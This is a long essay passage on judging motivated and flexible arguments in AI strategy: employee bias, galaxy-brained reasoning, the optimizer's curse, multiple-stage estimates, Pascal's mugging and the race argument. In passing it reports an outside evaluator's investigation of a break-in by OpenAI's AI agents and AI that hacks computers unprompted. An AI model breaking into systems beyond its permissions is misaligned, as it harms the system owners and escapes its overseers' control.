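People may also join a company because they already believe in its strategy. In the discussion of Rowe's essay, Ben West wrote that he knew of few people whom AI companies had corrupted, and that those he knew who worked on making models more capable seemed to have been open to such work beforehand. Another participant replied that intelligent people who had been corrupted would still seem thoughtful and have reasons that are hard to dismiss, so West was asking for evidence that would rarely turn up.

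If employees support their company's strategy because it hired people who already agreed with it, the job didn't bias their reasoning, but their agreement still isn't good evidence that the strategy is right. Suppose 1,000 researchers honestly study the strategy and 100 conclude that it is good. If the company hires only from those 100, all its staff will sincerely support the strategy, even though nine in ten of the people who studied it rejected it.

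Bias and selection need different remedies. Paying staff in cash instead of shares might reduce bias, but it wouldn't change who applies. To correct for selection, an outsider would have to seek out people who considered working at the company and decided against it.

Changes within one person are harder to explain by selection. In a discussion on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a former Google employee recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining the company, and slowly more cynical again after leaving. Inside knowledge does not explain this well either, since people do not usually forget what they learned about an industry within a few years of leaving it. This is one person's recollection, but a survey that followed people into and out of AI companies could test for the same pattern.

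Some people who seem to be rationalizing are just doing their job. In a comment on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, the head of Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, said that others often expected her to defend poverty as the most important cause, though she was deeply uncertain which cause was best. But she added that people who always have to argue for one view can easily come to hold it more strongly, as the debaters did.

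### The interests of critics

Critics of AI companies have interests too. Some work for organizations that warn about AI, and some have built an audience or a reputation by opposing the companies. Competitors gain when a rival's reputation suffers. Convergence can therefore be suspicious among critics as well. For example, a writer who has opposed large technology companies for twenty years because of their market power might conclude that shutting down their AI projects, which he already had reason to favor, is also the best way to prevent extinction.

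*Motivation gaps* (2024), by a skeptic about extinction risk from AI, argues that people who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to organize, raise money and prepare answers to every objection, while people who think the danger is small have little reason to do anything about it. The essay put funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars, with hundreds of people working on it full time, but found almost no organizations devoted to arguing that the danger was overblown. It compares this to a man who hears from Christian missionaries at his door and waits for atheists to come and give the other side, but none do because hardly any care enough to knock on doors.

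The side that believes it has more at stake will usually have better-prepared arguments, whether or not it is right. The skeptic's motives included amusement and annoyance at certain prominent figures, and the essay concedes that people who bother to write criticism are often unusually hostile. The essay also predicted that companies would start paying for skepticism once safety rules threatened their profits. By May 2026, Rowe was reporting that political spending by opponents of AI safety was growing.

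No critic has a stake comparable to a founder's shares in a trillion-dollar company, but smaller interests can also bias people, so a listener should discount both sides' arguments. If each side is about as likely to produce a persuasive case when wrong as when right, hearing both should leave her views roughly unchanged. She would then have to check the premises herself or find someone who gains nothing from either answer.

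### When the suspicion goes too far

Lewis did not think that a suspicious pattern made a belief unreasonable. Someone who heard the case for far-future causes might have good grounds for rejecting it and keep supporting poverty charities. He also admitted that he could not think of good examples of the error among people working on far-future causes, which include AI risk, and that his own bias might be the reason.

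Some effective altruists have since complained that people rely too heavily on the essay. They object that its argument is speculative and that good causes often bring other benefits. Clean energy, for example, slows climate change and reduces air pollution. Defenders of the heuristic reply that the best option for one goal still differs from the best option for another. Taking sulfur out of diesel cleans the air but does little for the climate, and a campaign to replace meat would start with chicken to spare the most animals but with beef to cut the most emissions.

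The complaint is stronger where direct evidence is poor. If nobody can measure what improves the far future, a charity's proven success at something related may be as good a guide as any. Lewis conceded in a note that a related measure sometimes predicts better than a direct estimate. AI strategy is also short of direct evidence, so a company could argue that commercial success is a reasonable proxy for influence over safety. It would still have to show that the two are correlated and that other proxies, such as published safety research or support for regulation, are not better.

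Weaker claims also deserve less suspicion. Lewis thought it implausible that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but quite plausible that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and somewhat worse on taste. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is closer to the second claim. He wrote that the company might be the best place for him to help, but that he was not confident of it. He also openly counted money, security and his family among his reasons for taking the equity. His case requires far less coincidence than the claim that the best-paid job in AI is also the best one for humanity.

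## Arguments that could justify almost anything

"Galaxy-brained" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it reaches an absurd conclusion. Vitalik Buterin's *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025) is about styles of argument that anyone can use to justify almost anything.

Buterin compares galaxy-brain resistance, the difficulty of misusing a style of argument in this way, to falsifiability in science. A style of argument that supports every decision doesn't help anyone choose, just as a theory that fits every observation doesn't help anyone predict. But falsifiability applies to a single claim, which evidence could contradict, while galaxy-brain resistance applies to a whole style of argument. A falsifiable claim can therefore still support a very flexible argument. For example, "AI will do most office work by 2035" is falsifiable, because we can wait and see. But if a company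 uses that prediction to justify automating offices now, nobody will find out whether the automation would have happened without the company.

### Four flexible patterns

Four of the patterns Buterin criticizes come up often in AI strategy. One is the argument that a technology is coming anyway, so people may as well help it come sooner. Inevitability alone does not support this, because if nothing can change the outcome, refusing to help does no harm either. The speaker needs another premise, such as that sooner is better or that he would do the work more carefully than others, and he can pick whichever suits him. A logger could use the same argument to defend clearing an old forest.

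Buterin gives three replies to the inevitability argument. First, a few people and companies make much of the progress in AI, so the field would slow noticeably if one of them stopped. No one would immediately take their place, as someone might if a wheat farmer quit. Second, one company's refusal can set an example, even if others take years to follow it. Third, the choice isn't all or nothing, because a company that is trying to automate the whole economy could instead build tools that keep people involved. These replies show that a technology's speed and form still depend on people's choices, which is enough to undercut the case for hurrying even if no one can stop the technology forever. Inevitability is also a premise of the race argument, which needs separate treatment because its defenders want to build the technology first, not just sooner.

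Job seekers make a similar argument when they say that AI companies have so many applicants that someone else would do the work anyway. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours answers this in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so if the work is harmful, the next candidate would probably have done less harm. High salaries also suggest that these companies are short of talent.

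An anonymous adviser quoted in the same guide made a more careful version of the argument. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to the work of making AI more capable, and what she learned could help safety research much more. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If all that work raises the chance that AI kills eight billion people by 10 percentage points, one researcher's share is about 130,000 expected deaths. The adviser may still be right that the benefits are larger, but the small fraction does not show that. 80,000 Hours was wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it would not say the argument is never right.

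Appeals to vast long-term benefits can support almost any action because the speaker can make the benefits as large as he likes. Suppose a project would kill a million people but might allow 10<sup>15</sup> people to live in the future. If we weight each outcome by its probability, the project is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that future by more than one in a billion. Nobody can tell whether a project raises or lowers the chance by such a small amount. So one person can claim that speeding up AI protects the far future, another that stopping it does, and both can say that nothing else matters by comparison.

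People who ask for power now and promise to do good with it later must at first behave just as selfish people would. They raise money, beat competitors and collect allies. The difference appears only when they keep or break the promise, and by then nobody may be able to hold them to it. The promise is more credible if they have to keep part of it early, for example if a founder gives outsiders the power to dismiss him while the company is still small.

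People in almost any job at almost any institution can claim to do more good from within, because a decent employee can nearly always hope to prevent something bad. The benefits are hard to see because many of them are harms that did not happen, and her daily work may look just like that of a colleague who fully supports the institution. She can also take anything the institution does as a reason to stay, because she can read good behavior as a sign that her influence is working and bad behavior as a sign that she is needed even more.

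### The substitution test

A simple test of an argument's flexibility is whether a rival could use the same words to defend the opposite, or an egoist could use them for a selfish end. If so, a listener has little reason to accept the conclusion based on the words alone. "We have to lead so that AI turns out well" fails the test because every frontier developer can say it about itself.

Nearly every slogan could justify almost anything, so it is fairer to test the whole argument. A surgeon or a quack could say, "This will hurt, but you'll be better off." But the surgeon can add that a scan shows an inflamed appendix, and invite any other doctor to look at it. A quack with a healthy patient could not safely make that offer. The listener should concentrate on details like the scan, which would be false or risky to claim for someone without a real justification.

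Some words also constrain a speaker more than others. In decentralized finance, which provides financial services on blockchains without banks, Buterin prefers to promote "low-risk" projects rather than "good" ones, because almost anyone can find a standard afterward by which their project is good. The owner of a gambling site could say that it attracts new users or pays for useful software. He would find it much harder to call the site low-risk if other people could see his customers losing their savings.

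People can stretch the term "low-risk" too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The losses proved the agencies wrong, but a banker who had called the same securities good for society could have kept defending that claim. Similarly, an AI company runs a greater risk of being proved wrong if it says a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon than if it calls the model's release responsible.

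### Should a safety researcher join?

Suppose a frontier AI developer offers a job to a safety researcher who believes its technology might kill everyone. Buterin advises people in her position not to work for a company that is speeding up progress in frontier, fully autonomous AI. He favors hard rules like this one as protection against clever reasoning. She could follow the rule without estimating how much good she would do at the company. A high salary and interesting work would probably bias that estimate. But the rule would also keep her out of any jobs at such companies that do more good than harm.

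Carlsmith makes a candid case for joining a frontier AI company. He argues that these companies are unusually well placed to do safety research on the newest models, show the public what dangerous behavior looks like, and support regulation or a pause. He concedes that an employee should, by default, expect to strengthen whatever her company is doing, good or bad. But he thinks some jobs do good even at companies that make the world worse. He also thinks Anthropic probably makes the world better, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that imagining this properly means considering what all of its staff would be doing instead.

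Part of Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is flexible, since even if the company does more harm than good, that would not settle whether to work there. One commenter wrote that the essay read as a full justification for not joining. But Carlsmith also made himself easier to check. Before he joined, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He wrote that he would see a strong reason to leave if he could not do roughly as much public writing as he wanted. His other conditions are vaguer. He hopes to leave if he decides that joining was a mistake, and he thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, but another commenter had to ask what would make dropping out the right decision.

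Published career advice falls between Buterin's and Carlsmith's positions. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced a revised guide, explaining that recent events had made them more concerned about these jobs, and gave an overall verdict of "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding most roles, including sales, communications and work on more powerful models, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. It is more positive about safety research, some policy work, and securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says that hoping to influence a company's culture should not be a major reason to join.

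This distinction between roles does well on the substitution test. A sales manager could claim to do good from within, but not to protect model weights from thieves. 80,000 Hours thinks security work probably helps however irresponsible the company is. Safety research is harder to judge because it can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole field. The researcher's decision therefore depends heavily on whether her project would do more to make the company safer than to speed it up.

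She also needs a realistic idea of her influence. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines ten worried employees at a company that mostly ignores the danger. He expects them to succeed only with measures that are cheap, use little computing power and hardly inconvenience their colleagues. This argument for working from within is harder to misuse than a general hope of steering the company, because he predicts what the ten will fail to get as well as what they will achieve.

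Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that two people who lead safety teams at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. So at least some insiders could publicly criticize their employer while still working there.

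OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while one of them, Mikita Balesni, believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Another, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. METR had already published a detailed report on the incident, so OpenAI's staff may have contributed to useful outside scrutiny. Whichever account is right, employees can influence a company from within only as long as it allows them to.

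Leaving can have an effect too. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Coxon gave up his equity to leave (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026), which makes a selfish motive less likely. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. Two of its three examples from OpenAI are about people who left, one for a government AI institute and one to found a forecasting group. The third is about current employees who won commitments on the company's political activities.

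These cases make the argument for joining harder to disprove. If a researcher can count both staying and resigning as influence, nothing that happens later will show that she was wrong to join. She can guard against this by writing down, before she accepts, what she expects to achieve in her first year that an outside group such as METR could not.

### When a flexible argument is right

An argument that could justify almost anything can still be true in a particular case. Some jobs would go to an equally good candidate if the first choice turned them down, and some people who seek power do use it well. An argument's flexibility is a reason to give it little weight, but not to adopt the opposite view.

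The claim that we live in unprecedented times is a good example. People make it in every financial bubble to explain why the old rules no longer apply. It may be accurate about AI, since no earlier technology could break into another company's computers without anyone asking it to. But even if it is accurate, we can't infer from it which rules to drop. Someone who wants to build faster can use it as easily as someone who wants to stop. It also weakens the case for any clever plan offered in place of the old rules, because if nothing like this has happened before, nobody has tested the plan.

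Calling an argument galaxy-brained can be a way to avoid answering it. The label fits almost any long argument that someone dislikes, so the label itself fails the substitution test. A tobacco executive in the 1950s could have used it to dismiss the statistics linking cigarettes to cancer, and an AI executive could use it today to dismiss warnings about extinction. A critic who uses the label fairly should be able to name a bad conclusion that the same reasoning would support, or identify a premise flexible enough to justify almost anything.

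### Refusing an argument one cannot answer

Often a listener can do neither, because she doesn't know the subject well enough. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends people who refuse to be persuaded in that situation. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

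Reading other cranks freed Alexander, because they all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted each other. They variously traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or waves from a meteor strike. If four incompatible theories all seem proven, the feeling of proof is right at most one time in four. Alexander concluded that his own sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now brings him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

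He thinks most people should do this most of the time, because otherwise any skilled politician or swindler could talk them into anything. Doctors do something similar when they ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for reviews of all the evidence.

A law student who commented on the essay described a case where such a refusal would have been right. Many able people once had persuasive arguments for compulsory sterilization, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed it. Only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented. He gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether he had a good answer to the arguments or simply refused to accept them. The student thought Butler was wrong about almost everything else, so Butler may have been right here by luck.

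Alexander admits that the habit has drawbacks. People who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or follow quack medicine, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. The habit also leads people to reject whatever sounds strange in their own circle, which for some is the claim that astrology does not work. Alexander goes further than his reasoning allows when he says he would not admit even the slightest possibility that the new theory is right. If an argument gives him no evidence either way, he should keep his earlier estimate of the theory's probability, which need not be zero.

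The habit is harder to apply in AI strategy than in ancient history, because there is no settled body of experts to rely on. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. That estimate is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show whether a careful company should race, wait or shut down. It is also often unclear what refusing to act would mean. A researcher can turn down a job offer, but a government deciding whether to halt AI development has no such neutral option, since letting the companies continue could be as dangerous as stopping them.

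Rejecting all strange arguments would also have meant ignoring early warnings about AI, which sounded very strange at first. A researcher can reduce this problem by still considering strange arguments but not acting on them. If she can't find the flaw in an argument for building something dangerous, she can keep studying the argument and ask others to look for the flaw, without helping to build the thing in the meantime.

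## Weighing uncertain indirect benefits against direct harm

A listener who can't find the flaw in a reversal argument can still ask how much the promised benefit is worth given its uncertainty. She should presume that the direct effect matters more until someone has examined the details. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* states this rule while discussing pauses in AI development, though it accepts that an indirect effect sometimes outweighs the direct one.

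People usually have better evidence about direct effects, which come sooner and depend less on how others respond. Town officials who close a bridge know that drivers will have to go around, but they know much less about whether those drivers will switch to the train. The action alone is enough to cause the direct harm, while the indirect benefit also depends on every later step working.

### Five uncertain steps

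Suppose an action is certain to cause 10 units of harm and brings 100 units of benefit only if five steps all succeed. If each step has a 60% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all five succeed 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 7.8%, of the time. The benefit is then worth 7.8 units on average, which is less than the harm, so the action is bad. At 70% per step, the benefit is worth 16.8 units and the action is good. The expected benefit equals the harm at about 63% per step.

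| Chance per step | Worth of the benefit, three steps | Five steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 34.3 | 16.8 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 51.2 | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| 90% | 72.9 | 59.0 | 47.8 |

Hardly anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance when judging something like whether a rival company will copy a safety practice, so a small bias can decide the answer. Overestimating each of the five steps by 3.5 percentage points, half the gap between the two sides in the debating experiments, turns 60% into 63.5% and raises the benefit to 10.3, just enough to make a bad action look good. A bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, so the errors don't partly cancel out as random ones would.

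*Why They Disagree* (2025) broke real arguments about AI risk into their premises and found that they typically had four to seven, with a median of five. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument left at least one premise unstated. Value judgments and definitions were the most likely to be left unstated, so a hidden premise isn't always about whether some event will happen.

Leaving out a necessary step can greatly inflate the estimated benefit. If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding, adding two forgotten steps cuts the estimate from 16.8 to 8.2. The charity evaluator GiveWell discussed such omissions in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), using the example of an argument for having one's body frozen after death. The argument rested on ten propositions that its author thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If just one of them actually had a 1 in 100,000 chance of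 being true, the calculation would be badly wrong. GiveWell argued that missing steps and overestimated probabilities generally make unusual plans look better than they are, so correcting these errors tends to favor what people have already tried.

### The optimizer's curse

People can overestimate a benefit even when nobody wants a particular answer. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is usually one whose value was overestimated.

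Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when we choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is on average at least as high as the option's true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

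The disappointment grows with the number of options people compare. If all the options are worth zero and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking of three options looks, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The figure rises to 1.54 for ten options and about two for 30.

The same thing happens when people search for arguments. Suppose a plan is worth nothing, and its backers estimate its value in ten different ways, each with a standard deviation of 20 units. The highest estimate will average about 31. If they present only that one, the plan will seem to justify a harm of 10 units, even though nobody lied or reasoned carelessly. A related problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises when whoever has the most optimistic estimate can act alone.

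Smith and Winkler found that the optimizer's curse is worst when the options have equal true values, as is the case for ten estimates of the same plan. It weakens as the true values move apart, though more slowly than they first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all ten estimates assume that safety research needs frontier models, they will be too high or too low together, so picking the highest will inflate the result less.

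The curse also biases choices toward plans that are hard to evaluate. Suppose ten simple plans have estimates with a standard deviation of 10, ten elaborate plans have estimates with a standard deviation of 40, and all twenty are actually worth nothing. On average, the highest estimate will be about 15 among the simple plans and about 62 among the elaborate ones. Anyone who searches widely for the most valuable plan will therefore tend to pick one whose value is hard to check.

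Overestimating benefits does not always lead to a bad choice, since the option with the highest estimate may still be the best one. But in a reversal argument, the benefit must also outweigh a harm, so exaggerating it can lead people to act when they should have done nothing.

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what similar plans usually achieve, and to shrink rough estimates more. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives a formula that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote up at its request. If similar plans are worth zero on average, the formula becomes

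adjusted value = estimate × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose s is 20 and someone estimates that a plan is worth 50. If e is 10, the adjusted value is 40. If e is 40, it is only 10.

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst objected that this remedy needs records of how past estimates turned out, which speculative causes rarely have. When estimating the chance that someone would build a working computer copy of a human brain within the analyst's lifetime, the analyst moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then compromised on 1 in 1,000. Nobody can say how much to shrink a number like that. The analyst recommended judging a plan with several different models and favoring projects whose results people can observe. AI strategists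 have the same problem, because working out s or e would require a set of past attempts to make superintelligence safe, and none exists.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a sound argument look weak. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized the practice of dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. His example came from the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

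Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. The five-step example can underestimate the chance of success for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that other AI companies are broadly cooperative. If they are, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if they aren't, each has a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance on its own, but all five succeed about 30% of the time, because success at the early steps suggests that the companies are cooperative. Once four steps have succeeded, the fifth has an 89% chance. The benefit is then worth about 30 instead of 7.8, and the action is good.

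He also warned that people forget alternative routes to the same benefit. If two independent plans each have a 7.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 15%. Finally, people are reluctant to give a stage a very high probability. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage plan more than an 11% chance, even if the plan is sound.

These are mistakes in choosing the numbers, and multiplying is still correct when the numbers are right. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters used stages all the time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith acknowledged that splitting an argument into more premises can lower the final probability, but warned that using very few can hide how many things have to be true.

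Knowing about the fallacy doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor by 2043. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They also checked whether they had overlooked alternative routes or failed to update on earlier steps, and thought they had done neither. But AI has since advanced so quickly that their figure looks far too low.

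Their analysis shows that success at one step can make a later one harder. They expected progress toward AGI to increase the risk of war and of strict regulation, either of which could stop that progress. Similarly, a careful company that takes the lead may alarm its rivals into speeding up, even though its plan depends on them slowing down. So a defender who says a plan's steps support each other should name the common cause and explain why it helps at each step.

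People also make these mistakes when they estimate harm. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated this objection, writing that he had allowed for the earlier stages and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. Harms showed that stages can also make a catastrophe look likely. If humanity must survive AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone puts the chance of survival at 99% for each year because that feels reasonable, the total chance of disaster is 63%.

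### Direct harms rest on assumptions too

The five-step example treats the direct harm as certain, which tilts it toward caution. In AI strategy the harm is often uncertain. Whether a more capable model hurts anyone, for example, depends on what happens after a company trains it. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe had six premises, including that people would have strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan and understand how to gain power, and that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. He multiplied his probabilities for the premises to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and by May 2022 had raised that estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

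If the harm of 10 has a 50% chance of happening, the expected harm is 5, and a benefit worth 7.8 outweighs it. The presumption should therefore favor whichever effect has better evidence. That is usually the direct one, but a well-tested indirect benefit can deserve more weight than a speculative direct harm.

This doesn't mean that a developer can dismiss a harm by calculating that it is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a disaster X is

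P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the original estimate. The same possibility of error usually lowers the estimated benefit, because an elaborate plan is unlikely to work as well as promised if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

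### When an indirect effect earns trust

Needle exchanges are a good example of an indirect benefit that people can trust. Giving clean needles to people who inject drugs looks like helping them harm themselves, but it also means fewer of them catch HIV. The causal chain is short, since someone with a clean needle has less reason to share a used one, which spreads the virus. Researchers can measure the mechanism by testing returned needles for the virus. Infection figures can show within a few years if the program isn't working, and the city can then close it.

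Early feedback is valuable even for a long chain. In the five-step example at 60% per step, acting all at once does 10 units of harm for an expected benefit of 7.8, a net loss of 2.2. Suppose instead that the first two steps can be tried for 2 units of harm, and the other 8 come only if the plan continues. The first two steps succeed 36% of the time. If they do, the remaining three have a 21.6% chance of success, so the expected benefit is 21.6, which exceeds the remaining harm of 8. The staged plan has an expected value of −2 + 0.36 × (21.6 − 8), or about 2.9, so it is worth trying.

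Some of Anthropic's hopes can be checked this way. Outsiders can count how many rivals copy one of its safety practices, and the company could make further expansion depend on that number. But outsiders can't yet test whether the copied practices would prevent a catastrophe with much more powerful models. Some harms also can't be divided into stages. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back.

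GiveWell asks for stronger support the stranger a conclusion is. It also limits how much a very uncertain chain of reasoning can affect a decision, however large the potential benefit. It still values such chains for generating ideas and exposing assumptions. A strategist can follow this advice by using a five-step argument to decide what to investigate, but requiring better evidence before acting on it in a way that does direct harm.

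### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Putting a limit on uncertain arguments seems wrong if the stakes are large enough. If the benefit is a trillion instead of 100, even a tiny chance of it should outweigh a harm of 10. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the same reasoning leads the philosopher Blaise Pascal to give his wallet to an unarmed mugger. The wallet is worth as much to him as one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the promise is true, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average.

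GiveWell argued that the same shrinkage formula protects people from such offers. Value can be measured on a scale where the true worth of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone claims that an action is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so larger promises count for less. But this result assumes that the values of actions follow a normal distribution, which makes enormous values almost impossible from the start.

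In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) reached a less comforting answer. In his example, Pascal expects the right probability to be around 10<sup>−16</sup> but knows that he often misjudges such tiny numbers by several powers of ten. If Pascal estimates 10<sup>−12</sup>, he should divide that estimate by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seemed to return 100 times its cost but accept one that seemed to return 1,000 times. Larger errors call for a larger discount, but the discount is always finite, so a big enough promise will always persuade him. Worse, if his estimate is surprisingly low, he should raise it, which makes him more willing to deal with the muggers who look least honest.

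Someone can make such an offer without claiming magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect it.

A warning about AI can involve huge stakes without being a Pascal's mugging, since Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, more than 10%, is far from tiny. The problem arises when someone defends a particular action by citing its tiny chance of saving the world. If the action also has a tiny chance of causing the catastrophe, larger stakes raise the expected harm as well as the expected benefit. Suppose training a model has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity and a two-in-a-million chance of destroying it. The expected harm is twice the expected benefit, however much humanity's future is worth.

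## The argument for building dangerous AI first

The race argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. Its defenders usually accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and argue that the danger is smaller if they build it than if they leave it to others. The full argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
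3. Being first, or near the front, gives us influence over how others build it.
4. Our entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel these gains.
5. If we get ahead, we will spend the lead on safety.

A company needs influence over its rivals only if it expects to lose to them. Every version of the argument depends on the premise about speed, because a new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry.

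### How a safer company can make things worse

Suppose an existing developer would cause a disaster with a probability of 20%. A more careful company would cause one with a probability of 15% if it got there first, and it has a 30% chance of doing so. But its entry makes both companies hurry, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters, the risk is

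0.30 × 17% + 0.70 × 22% = 20.5%.

The company makes a disaster slightly more likely even though it is safer than its rival.

Let r be the rival's risk, s the entrant's risk, p the entrant's chance of winning, and a the risk that its entry adds to everyone. Entry lowers the total risk only if

p × (r − s) > a.

In the example, the left side is 0.30 × 5, or 1.5 points, which is less than 2. To do any good, the company would need a chance of winning above 40%, or a risk of its own below about 13%.

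The company's influence on its rival can make entry worthwhile. If the company publishes safety methods that cut the rival's risk by one point, the total falls to 19.8%. But if the company's own risk is really 17%, higher than it estimated, the total is 20.4% and entry is harmful again. Nobody can measure these risks to within two points, and the company has a strong incentive to underestimate its own.

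With several rivals, the effect of entering also depends on whose chance of winning the entrant takes. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, one with a 10% risk of disaster and the other with 30%. The overall risk is again 20%. An entrant with a 15% risk and a 30% chance of winning lowers the overall risk to 15.5% if it takes that chance entirely from the careless developer, but raises it to 21.5%, before counting any acceleration, if it takes it entirely from the careful one. A company that hires safety-minded researchers from its rivals may also leave those rivals less careful.

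The original example assumes that someone will certainly build dangerous AI. If there were a 10% chance that nobody would, and the careful company's entry removed that chance, staying out would carry a risk of only 18%. Entering would then raise the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

### What the founders wrote

Sam Altman made the race argument in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

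Altman gave no reason in that email for thinking his group would be safer than Google, but he gave some later. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and to reduce conflicts of interest he proposed paying researchers in a way that did not depend on what they built. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

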